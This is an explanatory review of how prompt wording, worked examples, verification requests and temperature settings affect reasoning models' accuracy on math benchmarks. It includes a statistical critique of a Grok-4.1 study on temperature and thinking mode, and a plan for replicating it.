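One problem shows why Llama gained most. Someone has 10 liters of orange drink that is two-thirds water, spills one liter, and adds the rest to 15 liters of pineapple drink that is three-fifths water. The mixture contains 9 × 2/3 + 15 × 3/5 = 15 liters of water. Llama began its reply to the plain prompt with "16 liters". It then worked out the correct total of 15, kept calculating, and went back to 16. Mathstral, which was trained for mathematics, wrote out the steps first and got 15. The team chose this problem to illustrate the difference, and Llama sometimes writes good solutions without the phrase.

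Like leakage, a phrase that raises only the non-thinking score narrows the measured gap between the modes by the same amount.

For hybrid models that already write out their working with thinking off, the phrase matters much less. Sang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Format Sensitivity in Qwen3 Math Reasoning Evaluation*, ran four Qwen3 models, from 4 to 32 billion parameters, in non-thinking mode. These are the averages over the four models, with 16 responses per problem:

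| Instruction after the problem | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.2% | 27.8% | 22.8% |
| Think step by step, answer in a box | 81.8% | 25.2% | 21.9% |
| Solve step by step, answer on a last line starting "Answer:" | 51.3% | 14.4% | 6.5% |

Adding the boxed instruction raised each model's MATH500 score by 1.0 to 2.1 points. Part of that gain may come from formatting, because the grader looked for a boxed answer in both conditions but only one prompt included the instruction. On AIME, the change for individual models ranged from a loss of 3.7 points to a gain of 1.3. Sampling noise alone could give such a difference a standard error of up to 2.8 points, so the AIME results don't show that the instruction lowers accuracy.

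The answer format had a far larger effect than the request for steps. With the "Answer:" format, Qwen3-4B put the right answer in a box anyway in 18.1% of its responses, and the grader missed it. Counting these responses as correct raises the model's combined score on the three tests from 35.6% to 53.7%, still well below the 74.7% it reached with the boxed instruction. Sang and colleagues suspect that the unfamiliar format also weakened the model's reasoning. The stricter grader used with that format may also have contributed to the remaining gap, at least on MATH500, because it compared answers character by character and could reject an equivalent expression.

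A more detailed request can still help a model that reasons visibly. In *p1*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to write system prompts for Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which has no thinking block. The best prompt instructed the model to write the equivalent of a thinking block in its visible answer, an unedited stream of thought that included dead ends, doubts and backtracking. It raised accuracy on AIME 2025 from 47.0% to 54.0% and on AIME 2026 from 54.4% to 62.2%, averaged over 64 responses per problem.

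Most of the other prompts had much smaller effects. The team trained prompts on five selections of AIME 2024 problems, and these prompts changed AIME 2025 scores by between −2.1 and +7.0 points. Training on all 30 problems added only 0.2 points. A system prompt that helps with one problem often hurts on another, so most prompts score about the same over a whole exam.

### Demanding an immediate answer

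The opposite kind of prompt forbids written working. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) tells the model to answer directly "WITHOUT showing the reasoning process" and to put an integer after a marker. A model may not follow such an instruction, so the evaluator must check that the output contains only an answer. Some APIs also let the developer write the start of the reply. If the reply already contains "Answer:", the model normally continues with a number.

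Claude Opus 4.5 answered 45% of 907 mostly easy competition problems correctly under these conditions, after seeing ten solved examples. With up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning, it solved 90.6%. That gain of about 45 points is much larger than the 7 to 12 points that thinking added for most Qwen3 models on MATH500, although many of the 907 problems come from middle-school contests. The models and problems differ, and so does the baseline, because Qwen3's non-thinking mode could write out a solution.

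Opus 4.5 also did better when the prompt contained extra text that held no reasoning. Placing the numbers 1 to 300 after the problem raised its immediate-answer score from 45% to 51%, and repeating the problem several times had about the same effect. Changing how the prompt described the filler made almost no difference. A row of dots before the answer did not help in Wei and colleagues' 2022 experiment, so newer models seem able to use the extra positions for some computation. The model can't write intermediate results there, which may be why the gain is small compared with the gain from real reasoning.

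Prompts that ask for an immediate answer can also reveal memorisation. On MATH and past AIME and AMC problems, Opus 4.5 gave the right answer 80–90% of the time without writing out any working, and its accuracy had no apparent relation to difficulty. A model that was calculating the answers should fail more often on harder problems.

### Asking for steps with thinking on

In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke and colleagues (2025) tested step-by-step prompts on the 198 science questions in GPQA Diamond, running each question 25 times per prompt. Among reasoning models, asking the model to "think step by step" rather than answer directly raised accuracy by about 3 points for o3-mini and o4-mini, lowered it by about 3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and made responses take 20–80% longer. Models without built-in reasoning generally gained more accuracy, though those that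 already explained their answers by default gained little.

The small effect on GPQA might not hold for problems that need a long chain of deductions, such as those in Olympiad mathematics. GPQA questions are multiple-choice, so a guess is right a quarter of the time, and many depend on specialist knowledge in biology, chemistry or physics.

Gao and colleagues also optimized system prompts for Qwen3-1.7B and tested them on competition mathematics. The model's starting score of 35.6% on AIME 2025 is close to the 36.8% that Qwen reports with thinking on and far above the 9.8% with it off, so these runs almost certainly used thinking mode. The best prompt added 1.4 points on AIME 2025 and 2.0 on AIME 2026, compared with 7.0 and 7.9 for the 4B Instruct model. On HMMT February 2026, it lowered the score by half a point. The gains may be smaller because thinking mode already produces the behavior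 the prompt is meant to elicit, or because a 1.7B model is worse at following a long system prompt.

### Worked examples

Chain-of-thought prompting originally used solved examples, but these can now lower accuracy even in models without a thinking mode. In Pushkin and colleagues' tests, adding eight examples from GSM8K's training set lowered Mathstral's score from 83.8% to 73.0% and Qwen2.5's from 88.6% to 86.4%. Llama's rose from 67.3% to 79.8%, still below the 81.4% it reached with the step-by-step phrase alone. The GSM8K solutions are terse, so a model that copies their style may work less carefully than it otherwise would. With eight examples it had written itself, Mathstral scored 83.3%, which still didn't beat the plain prompt.

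Examples also change the format of the answer, which can distort scores. Given one GSM8K example, Qwen2.5 scored 3.0% when software searched for the dataset's answer marker and 86.9% when a follow-up prompt asked the model for its final number. More examples taught it to use the marker, and with 16 the marker-based score rose to 81.1%, an increase that could be mistaken for better mathematics. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) likewise found that examples mainly align the output format in strong models and don't improve their reasoning.

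The damage can be much greater with thinking on. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) prompted reasoning models with DeepSeek-R1's long solutions to problems similar to the test problem. Accuracy on AIME 2025 fell by roughly 6–16% with one example and by up to 35% with three. Two of the five models were trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, so an unfamiliar style is unlikely to be the main cause.

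In one case, the example forbade certain neighbours in an arrangement. The test problem allowed two people to sit next to each other but did not allow anyone to have a neighbour on both sides. The model applied the example's simpler rule and banned all adjacent pairs. When the team used the example only to generate the reasoning and removed it before the final answer, accuracy recovered somewhat but stayed lower than with no example in the prompt.

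Examples remain useful for base models, which have not been trained as assistants and may not otherwise give the kind of response the evaluator wants. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that longer worked solutions in the prompt generally improved MATH500 scores, but its evaluation left out examples on harder problems because they can limit how long the model reasons.

### Instructions to check the answer

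A prompt can also include an instruction to verify the answer or solve the problem a second way. Dip, Zhou and Zhang (2026) tested this in *Think Again or Think Longer?* with a second call to Qwen3-4B. The model had to run at least two checks, such as substituting the answer back into the problem or using an independent method, and could change the answer only if a check failed.

| Approach | MATH500 accuracy | Average total tokens |
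|---|---|---|
| One attempt, limit of 4,096 tokens | 59.0% | 4,313 |
| The same attempt, then verification | 75.5% | 8,125 |
| One attempt, limit of 8,192 tokens | 76.0% | 5,124 |

Adding a second call for verification raised accuracy by 16.5 points, but giving the first attempt a higher token limit worked as well and used 37% fewer tokens. Many of the short attempts had failed because they ran out of tokens, so the second call helped partly by providing more.

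On GSM8K, 38 of the 1,319 first attempts hit the limit, and verification raised the number of correct answers among them from 6 to 20. Among the 1,281 attempts that finished, it lowered the number by about 14, because the model sometimes replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Overall accuracy stayed at 93.4%, while token use more than doubled. The drop among finished attempts agrees with Kang and colleagues' finding that rechecking a first answer inside the thinking block rarely improved it.

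### Wording that changes how much a model thinks

On models with adaptive thinking, a phrase in the prompt can affect whether the model produces a thinking block. Anthropic suggests adding "Please think hard before responding." to a message to encourage thinking and "Answer directly without deliberating." to discourage it. Unlike Qwen's /no_think command, these are ordinary requests, and Anthropic warns that their effect can depend on the exact wording. The discouraging phrase isn't reliable on Claude Haiku 5.5 or Claude Fable 5.2, so for those models Anthropic recommends lowering the effort level for individual messages instead.

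Some phrases worked because software gave them a special meaning. Anthropic's early guide to its coding tool Claude Code listed "think", "think hard", "think harder" and "ultrathink", each of which set a larger thinking budget, as Willison noted in *Claude Code*. The same words might not have had that effect on a model used outside Claude Code.

Stating a token limit in the prompt does little to control reasoning length. In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) told Qwen3-14B to be concise and gave it limits from 512 to 16,384 tokens. The instruction shortened its reasoning by 12–17%, but changing the limit had little effect. On GPQA Diamond, the median length stayed between about 3,700 and 3,900 tokens across all limits, and only 1.9% of responses stayed within the 512-token limit. Accuracy at any given cutoff changed little.

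A request to reason concisely and give a usable answer early had a larger effect. On 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test in many subjects, it cut the median length from 1,083 tokens to 679. When the software stopped the model at 512 tokens, accuracy was 63.5% with the request and 59.7% without it. With a 2,048-token limit, the difference was 1.0 point and could have been due to chance. The system prompts used to choose between modes in HRBench had similarly uneven effects.

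OpenAI and Google both advise developers to leave the reasoning to the model. For its o-series models, OpenAI recommended brief instructions and advised against "think step by step", according to The Decoder's *Boomer prompts don't work with its new reasoning models, OpenAI says*. It also suggested trying a prompt without examples first, which surprised the programmer Simon Willison, who considers examples the most powerful prompting technique. In its newer guide, *Prompt engineering*, OpenAI says only that reasoning models and GPT models might need different prompts. Google's guide to Gemini 3 suggests that developers who used chain-of-thought prompts to make Gemini 2.5 reason should try simpler prompts with the thinking level set to high. Anthropic also recommends adjusting the effort level first, but it still offers prompt wording for cases where that isn't enough.

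### Choosing prompts for an on/off test

An evaluator can use one fixed prompt in both modes or the best prompt for each. Suppose that a model gets these scores:

| | Plain prompt | Step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking off | 40% | 55% |
| Thinking on | 80% | 81% |
| Gain from thinking | 40 points | 26 points |

Both gains are correct. The first applies to someone who enters only the problem, and the second to someone who would otherwise ask for visible working. The phrase can replace 14 points of the toggle's benefit, which is the difference between the two gains.

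Comparing the two modes with the best prompt for each shows how much accuracy a careful user loses by turning thinking off. Here the step-by-step prompt is best in both modes, so the loss is again 26 points. For the larger Qwen3 models on AIME, the plain prompt might be better with thinking off.

Problems arise when the prompt wording changes with the mode for no stated reason. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Thinking Collapse in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) includes an instruction to reason step by step in thinking mode and removes it in non-thinking mode. In the invented example, this would give a gain of 41 points, and readers couldn't tell from the two scores that the wording accounted for up to 15 of them. The best design runs all four combinations of wording and mode. If that takes too much compute, a plain prompt with the same answer format in both modes is a reasonable default,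 since it changes only the toggle and doesn't prompt the non-thinking mode to imitate thinking mode.

Picking the best prompt also requires a separate set of problems. If five prompts are equally good and each score has a standard error of 2 points, the highest score will be about 2.3 points too high on average. Small differences between prompts also take many responses to confirm. On a 30-problem exam where the model has a 50% chance on every problem, it would take about 167 responses per problem with each prompt for a 2-point difference to equal two standard errors. Fewer responses would be enough if some problems were much easier than others, but the 16 in Sang and colleagues' tests would still be too few to confirm a difference that small.

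## Temperature, and its interaction with prompting

Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is, so it can affect accuracy with thinking on or off. Salah and Muneer (*Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models*, 2026) varied temperature, prompt wording and a reasoning toggle together on olympiad-level problems. Thinking greatly improved accuracy at every temperature they tried. They also make claims about how temperature changes that benefit and which prompt suits which temperature, but these are based on differences of a few responses.

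### From scores to probabilities

At each step, a language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the scores z₁, …, zₙ into probabilities, after dividing each score by the temperature T:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / [exp(z₁ / T) + … + exp(zₙ / T)]

Suppose a model has written "1071 = 2 × 462 +" and only three tokens could come next: 147 with a score of 4, 137 with a score of 2, and 157 with a score of 1. Their probabilities depend on the temperature as follows:

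| Temperature | 147 (correct) | 137 | 157 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 93.4% | 5.4% | 1.3% |
| 1.0 | 84.4% | 11.4% | 4.2% |

At temperature 0, the formula would divide by zero, so the software uses greedy decoding, which takes the token with the highest score.

Temperature changes how far apart the tokens' probabilities are, but not their order. It matters most where the scores are close. If 147 led the other two tokens by 10 points instead of 2 and 3, those two would each have a probability below 0.005% even at temperature 1.

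Most software also removes unlikely tokens before it picks one. Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With a top-p of 0.95, the software would drop 157 at temperature 1, because the first two tokens reach 95.8%. At temperature 0.6, it would keep only 147, which has a probability of 95.9%. Both examples assume that the software applies temperature before top-p, but some programs apply top-p first. A temperature setting is therefore hard to interpret without the top-p value used with it.

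### What chance does over a long response

In the divisor problem, one wrong token can make the answer wrong. If the model writes 137 instead of 147 and continues correctly from there, Euclid's method ends at 1 instead of 21. A thinking response has thousands of places where this could happen, but it also gives the model room to check the line, find that 2 × 462 + 137 is 1061 rather than 1071, and correct it.

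A rough calculation shows how much the second effect matters. Suppose that a solution takes 10,000 tokens, that each token has a small chance of introducing a serious error, and that the model either repairs none of these errors or nine in ten:

| Chance of an error per token | Correct, no repair | Correct, 90% repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 36.8% | 90.5% |
| 2 in 10,000 | 13.5% | 81.9% |

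Doubling the error rate lowers accuracy by 23 points without repair and by 9 points with it. These numbers are invented, and real errors aren't independent, but the example shows why a higher temperature need not ruin a long response. Any repair probably happens mostly before the model's first answer, since Kang and colleagues found that later checks rarely change that answer.

Random sampling can help too. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely opening, even if it leads to a dead end, while a higher temperature sometimes produces a different approach. Greedy decoding can also miss the most likely answer because it chooses the most likely token at each step. Several slightly different solutions can lead to the same correct number, and their combined probability can be higher than that of the one path greedy decoding follows.

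A worse problem with greedy decoding in long reasoning is endless repetition. Once a model has written the same passage two or three times, the repeated text makes another copy more likely. At temperature 0, if the most likely next token always continues the loop, the response repeats until it hits the token cap. With sampling, the model has a chance to leave the loop at every token. If that chance were 1%, the probability of staying in the loop for another 500 tokens would be about 0.7%. In practice, the chance of leaving can shrink as the copies accumulate, so sampling doesn't rule out loops.

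The DeepSeek-R1 paper reports that its long-reasoning models repeated themselves more under greedy decoding, and Qwen's model card for Qwen3-8B warns against greedy decoding in thinking mode. HRBench used greedy decoding, so such repetition may be one reason Qwen3.5-9B scored slightly lower on MATH500 with thinking on.

Temperature 0 doesn't guarantee identical responses. Small rounding differences between runs can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, and the text can diverge from there. This may be why HRBench's two greedy thinking runs on AIME differed by two problems.

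### Recommended values

Developers don't agree on a temperature for thinking, or on whether it should be higher or lower than the temperature for direct answers.

| Model | Thinking on | Thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.6, top-p 0.95 | 0.7, top-p 0.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.5–0.7 | No off mode |
| DeepSeek-V4 (setting in DeepSeek's own tests) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking and Kimi K2 (separate models) | 1.0 | 0.6 |
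| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.0 | No off mode |

Qwen's sample command for running Qwen3-8B uses the thinking values, with a top-k of 20. The non-thinking temperature is a little higher, but the lower top-p removes more tokens. In the three-token example, both settings would keep only the token "147". Their effects differ at steps where the probability is spread more evenly across tokens, and the lower top-p can easily matter more there than the extra 0.1 of temperature.

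According to Salah and Muneer, DeepSeek recommends the range for DeepSeek-R1 to prevent endless repetition. The Kimi figures are Moonshot AI's defaults, which are higher for its thinking model than for its ordinary one, whereas Qwen's temperature is lower for thinking. In November 2025, Google strongly recommended that developers leave Gemini 3's temperature at its default of 1.0.

A developer's recommended temperature may reflect the settings used in training, the results of tests, or both. It is also specific to a model, so the fact that Qwen3 and Kimi K2 Thinking both reason at length is not a good reason to use Qwen3's 0.6 for Kimi K2 Thinking.

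### Which models still accept a temperature

Most leading closed models no longer let users choose the temperature. Anthropic rejects any request to a current Claude model that sets temperature, top-p or top-k to a value other than the default, whether or not the model is thinking. The rule also covers Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, which let users turn thinking off. Since the API version of October 21, 2026, a request that includes any of the three settings fails on every Claude model, even at the default value.

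With an earlier API version, older models such as Claude Opus 4.6 accept a temperature only when thinking is off. If a reused script sets the temperature to 0 for the non-thinking runs and omits it for the thinking runs, the comparison changes both temperature and thinking.

OpenAI's models have the same problem. *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature and top-p whenever the reasoning effort is anything other than `none`. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna support `none`, so developers can vary the temperature, but only with reasoning off. Models without a `none` setting, such as GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, have no mode in which the temperature works, and the same is probably true of the GPT-6.2 models. The policy goes back at least to GPT-5.2, which a user lists as accepting a temperature at `none` in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum.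 The user adds that reasoning models generally allow no sampling settings.

In 2025, Google recommended keeping temperature at its default. It then deprecated temperature, top-p and top-k on July 21, 2026. Google Cloud now tells developers to remove these settings from all requests to Gemini 3 models because "the model manages its own sampling". Developers who want more predictable output are told to write explicit rules in the system prompt instead. Google also tells developers to remove the settings when moving to Gemini 4.

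The effect of sending a temperature anyway seems to vary. The software developer Vincent Schmalbach, summarizing Google's migration guide, reports that Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite accept the request but ignore the value. Whether Gemini 4 does the same is less clear, because Neon, which runs a gateway to Google's models, lists temperature as supported for Gemini 4 Argon on one of its endpoints.

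For research, a setting that a model silently ignores is worse than one it rejects. Researchers who ran Gemini 3.6 Flash at four temperatures would find about the same accuracy at each, and could easily conclude that the model is robust to temperature when it had ignored the setting.

| Models | Can users vary the temperature with thinking on? | With thinking off? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and all Claude 5 models | No | No |
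| Claude Opus 4.6, with an older API version | No | Yes |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | No | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | No off setting |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | No, the model ignores the value | No certain off setting |
| Qwen3, Qwen3.5, on the user's own machine | Yes | Yes |

Gemini 2.5 Flash might be another exception, because its reasoning can be turned off and Google Cloud's notice covers only the Gemini 3 series. But since September 18, 2026, Google has limited the 2.5 models to existing users. Moonshot AI fixes the temperature of Kimi K2.6 in its own API, along with top-p and the number of responses per request. In practice, a test that varies both the temperature and the toggle needs an open-weight hybrid model.

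### One response or many

Earlier research gave little reason to expect temperature to have a large effect on accuracy. Renze and Guven, whose work Salah and Muneer summarise, tested nine non-reasoning models on multiple-choice problems with five kinds of prompt. They found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between temperatures of 0 and 1.0. But their analysis averaged over the prompts, so it could have missed a case where one prompt did better at low temperatures and another at high ones.

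The best temperature also depends on how many responses the user collects. Consider two invented settings for the same model:

| Setting | One response | At least one correct in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Low temperature: always solves half the problems, never the rest | 50% | 50% |
| High temperature: 45% chance on every problem | 45% | 99.7% |

The low temperature is better for a single response, but the high one is far better if software can check the answers. A majority vote would probably favour the high temperature too, if the wrong answers were scattered. The example is extreme, but it shows why a result for pass@1 may not apply to repeated sampling.

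Salah and Muneer cite Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe's study of temperature in repeated sampling to support the idea that different temperatures lead to different solutions to hard problems. Salah and Muneer's own results allow a rough check. If the effect were large in their experiment, combining responses from several temperatures should have solved many more problems than any single setting did.

### 624 responses from Grok-4.1

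Salah and Muneer tested xAI's Grok-4.1 on the 39 AMO-Bench problems that software can grade. They crossed three settings:

- thinking on or off
- a plain prompt, or the same prompt with "Solve this step by step." at the start
- a temperature of 0, 0.4, 0.7 or 1.0

That makes 16 combinations. The model answered each problem once in each combination, for a total of 624 responses. Both prompts asked for the final answer in the same boxed format.

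One of the problems arranges the numbers 1 to 2025 in some order x₁, x₂, …, x₂₀₂₅ and asks for the greatest integer below the sum of the fractions x₁/x₂ + x₂/x₃ + … + x₂₀₂₄/x₂₀₂₅. The order isn't given, so the answer has to hold for every order. The 2,024 fractions multiply to x₁/x₂₀₂₅, which is at least 1/2025. Because an average is never below the corresponding geometric mean, the sum is at least:

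2024 × (1/2025)^(1/2024) ≈ 2016.4

Writing the numbers in increasing order gives about 2016.8, so the answer is 2016.

The paper prints two responses to this problem, both at temperature 0.4. With the plain prompt, Grok wrote only "2016". With the step-by-step prompt, it answered 14,569 and gave a page of explanation, in which it tried to make the sum as large as possible. The second response is an example of a long explanation based on a misread question, but this is only one problem, and the paper doesn't give the mode of either response.

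These are the results for the two modes, with both prompts combined:

| Temperature | Thinking off | Thinking on | Gain in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7/78 (9.0%) | 42/78 (53.8%) | 44.9 | 6.0 |
| 0.4 | 6/78 (7.7%) | 44/78 (56.4%) | 48.7 | 7.3 |
| 0.7 | 7/78 (9.0%) | 43/78 (55.1%) | 46.2 | 6.1 |
| 1.0 | 3/78 (3.8%) | 43/78 (55.1%) | 51.3 | 14.3 |
| All | 23/312 (7.4%) | 172/312 (55.1%) | 47.8 | 7.5 |

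The overall gain of 48 points is well beyond chance. The least favourable comparison in the experiment is between the highest non-thinking score for any single combination, 5 of the 39 problems, and the lowest thinking score, 20. Even if those two sets of solved problems didn't overlap at all, a sign test on the 20 to 5 split would give a p-value of 0.004. The gain is also similar to those of the two DeepSeek-V4 models on IMOAnswerBench, where thinking added between 43 and 53 points.

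### Does thinking help more at high temperatures?

Salah and Muneer claim that the benefit of thinking grows with temperature. They call this the "Reasoning Amplification Effect" and cite the rise in the ratio from 6.0 to 14.3 as evidence.

Nearly all of that rise comes from the denominator, the number of correct non-thinking responses, which fell by four, from 7 at temperature 0 to 3 at temperature 1.0. The number of correct thinking responses rose only from 42 to 43. With 4 correct non-thinking responses at temperature 1.0, the ratio would have been 10.8, and with 5 it would have been 8.6.

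Chance often produces a difference as large as the drop from 7 out of 78 to 3 out of 78. Fisher's exact test, which compares two proportions, gives a p-value of about 0.33, but it assumes that the responses are independent. They aren't quite, because the same 39 problems appear twice in each group, so the p-value is only a rough guide. The ratio also doesn't rise steadily with temperature, since it is almost the same at 0.7 as at 0.

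In percentage points, a measure less sensitive to a score close to zero, the gain moves only between 45 and 51.

Salah and Muneer interpret the pattern as evidence that reasoning acts as a guardrail. Without it, they argue, a temperature of 1.0 makes the output incoherent and accuracy nearly random. This explanation is plausible and follows the same logic as the repair calculation above, but they did not check the responses for incoherence. "Nearly random" also misdescribes the 3.8% accuracy on this test, because a random guess at a number or formula would almost never be right.

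The paper's first table is also easy to misread because it combines both modes. Accuracy is 31.4% at temperature 0, 32.1% at 0.4 and 0.7, and 29.5% at 1.0. The difference between 0 and 0.4 is one response out of 156. The drop from 0.7 to 1.0 is four responses, all in non-thinking mode, so it is not evidence that high temperature overwhelms the model's ability to correct itself while thinking.

Perhaps the clearest result about temperature is that it made little difference in thinking mode, where the total varied by only two responses out of 78 across the four temperatures. Salah and Muneer write that temperature effects become substantial when thinking is on, which these totals don't support. They also say the results validate DeepSeek's recommended range of 0.5 to 0.7, but the only temperature they tested in that range was 0.7, which did exactly as well as 1.0.

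The scores may also be flat because the temperature setting did not reach the model in thinking mode. Salah and Muneer sent their requests through OpenRouter, a service that passes them on to many companies' models, and the paper describes no check that the setting worked. An easy check is to repeat the same request several times, which should produce nearly identical reasoning at temperature 0 and more varied reasoning at 1.0.

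### Does the best prompt depend on temperature?

The paper's other main claim is that, in thinking mode, the plain prompt works best at moderate temperatures and the step-by-step prompt works best at the extremes.

| Temperature | Plain prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Difference in problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21/39 | 21/39 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 23/39 | 21/39 | +2 |
| 0.7 | 23/39 | 20/39 | +3 |
| 1.0 | 20/39 | 23/39 | −3 |
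| All | 87/156 (55.8%) | 85/156 (54.5%) | +2 |

Half of the pattern does not appear in the table. The two prompts tie at temperature 0, and the step-by-step prompt does no better there than at 0.4. It scores high only at 1.0, where it gets 23 out of 39, the best result in the table. The plain prompt reaches that score twice.

The largest gap between the two prompts at any temperature is three problems. In the case most favourable to the claim, the model solved three problems with one prompt that it missed with the other, and the reverse never happened. A sign test would then give a p-value of 0.25. A gap of two problems would give a p-value of at least 0.5.

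Between temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0, the plain prompt's score falls by three problems while the other prompt's rises by three. To judge this six-problem change in the difference between them, we need to know how much a score varies when the settings stay the same. We can estimate this from the paper, which reports that 62–67% of the problems (24 to 26 of the 39) had at least one correct response across the 16 combinations. All 172 correct thinking responses belong to these problems. Each problem had eight thinking responses, so the model solved each of these 24 to 26 in 83–90% of its thinking attempts on average.

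If all of those problems were equally hard, chance alone would give the score for one combination a standard deviation of 1.5 to 1.9 problems. The eight thinking scores in the table have a standard deviation of 1.3, so they vary no more than they would if neither the prompt nor the temperature had any effect.

On the same assumption, the swing of six problems is 1.6 to 2.0 standard errors. That would be mildly interesting if Salah and Muneer had predicted it for those two temperatures, but this pair has the largest swing of the six possible pairs. Testing all four gaps together gives a p-value of roughly 0.2 to 0.4. If the model were certain to solve some of the problems, the real noise would be smaller and the evidence a little stronger. The reversal could be real, but the experiment is too small to tell.

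The best single combination of temperature, prompt and mode solved 23 problems, and all 16 together solved at most 26. Using every combination added at most three problems, and repeating one setting several times might have added as many. These figures are therefore weak evidence that different temperatures help with different problems.

Salah and Muneer describe Grok's performance as unstable because it solved only one or two problems in every one of the 16 combinations. But those combinations include the non-thinking runs, which failed nearly everything. With thinking on, Grok was fairly consistent. The number also can't be two, because the two non-thinking runs at temperature 1.0 solved three problems between them, so one of those runs solved at most one.

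The paper attributes the plain prompt's lead to "Solve this step by step" interfering with reasoning that the model would do anyway. Meincke and colleagues' results are compatible with a small loss of this kind in some reasoning models, but Grok's overall difference of two responses out of 156 is too small to need an explanation. Comparing the prompts in non-thinking mode might have been more useful, since a request for steps is more likely to matter there. The paper's tables combine the two prompts in that mode, and with only 23 correct responses in total, a breakdown wouldn't have shown much.

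### Grading and the Grok toggle

About a quarter of the correct marks came from manual review. Automatic grading marked 22–24% of responses correct, and Salah and Muneer raised this to 29–32% after checking all 624 by hand. Many of the added marks were probably easy to decide, such as those for correct formulas left unsimplified. But the paper doesn't describe hiding the prompt, mode and temperature from the reviewers, and one or two generous decisions could create or remove a gap of three problems, though they would have little effect on the gap of 149 correct responses between the modes.

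Salah and Muneer describe the toggle as a parameter that turns reasoning on or off while everything else stays the same. Their paper doesn't establish whether the parameter switched one set of weights between two modes or sent the request to a different model. If two models were involved, the 48 points measure the difference between them, as in a comparison of Qwen's Instruct and Thinking versions. The paper also gives no token counts, so readers can't tell how much working Grok wrote in its visible answers with thinking off, though the low scores suggest that any such working helped little.

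Grok's 55.1% is not directly comparable with published AMO-Bench scores, which cover all 50 problems. Salah and Muneer give about 56.2% as the best result at the time, but Gemini 3 Pro scores 63.1% in the updated AMO-Bench paper. Newer models would very likely score higher, perhaps too high to show an effect of the prompt or temperature.

### What a decisive replication needs

Researchers should use an open-weight hybrid model such as Qwen3.5 and run it on their own machines. That settles the question about weights and lets them set the temperature in both modes and read the full reasoning. They should choose a size that solves about half of the problems with thinking on, and keep top-p and a generous token cap the same throughout. They should check the truncation rate at temperature 0 separately, because the model can get stuck repeating itself.

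Most of all, the experiment needs more responses. Take the swing between two prompts at two temperatures, which involves four scores. If the average of x(1 − x) over the problems is 0.15, where x is the chance of solving a problem, the sampling error of the swing is:

√(4 × 0.15 / (problems × responses per problem))

| Problems | Responses per problem in each combination | Standard error of the swing |
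|---|---|---|
| 39 | 1 | 12.4 points |
| 39 | 16 | 3.1 points |
| 117 | 16 | 1.8 points |

AIME 2026, Apex Shortlist and the 39 AMO-Bench problems would total 117 problems. With 16 responses to each, a true swing of 5 points on those problems would be easy to detect. A claim about competition mathematics in general would need a larger margin, since the size of the swing probably differs from problem to problem.

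Repeating all 16 combinations at that scale takes 29,952 responses, or about 540 million tokens at the lengths Qwen3.5-9B averaged on AIME 2025. That is a lot for a student project but manageable for a laboratory with a few GPUs. A smaller version could drop non-thinking mode and test only temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0, where Salah and Muneer saw the reversal. That would need 7,488 responses and about 170 million tokens.

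The researchers should also specify in advance which comparison they will test, hide the settings from anyone who grades by hand, and publish the result for every response. Others could then check whether the ranking of the prompts reverses as the temperature rises, and whether the same few problems cause the reversal each time.
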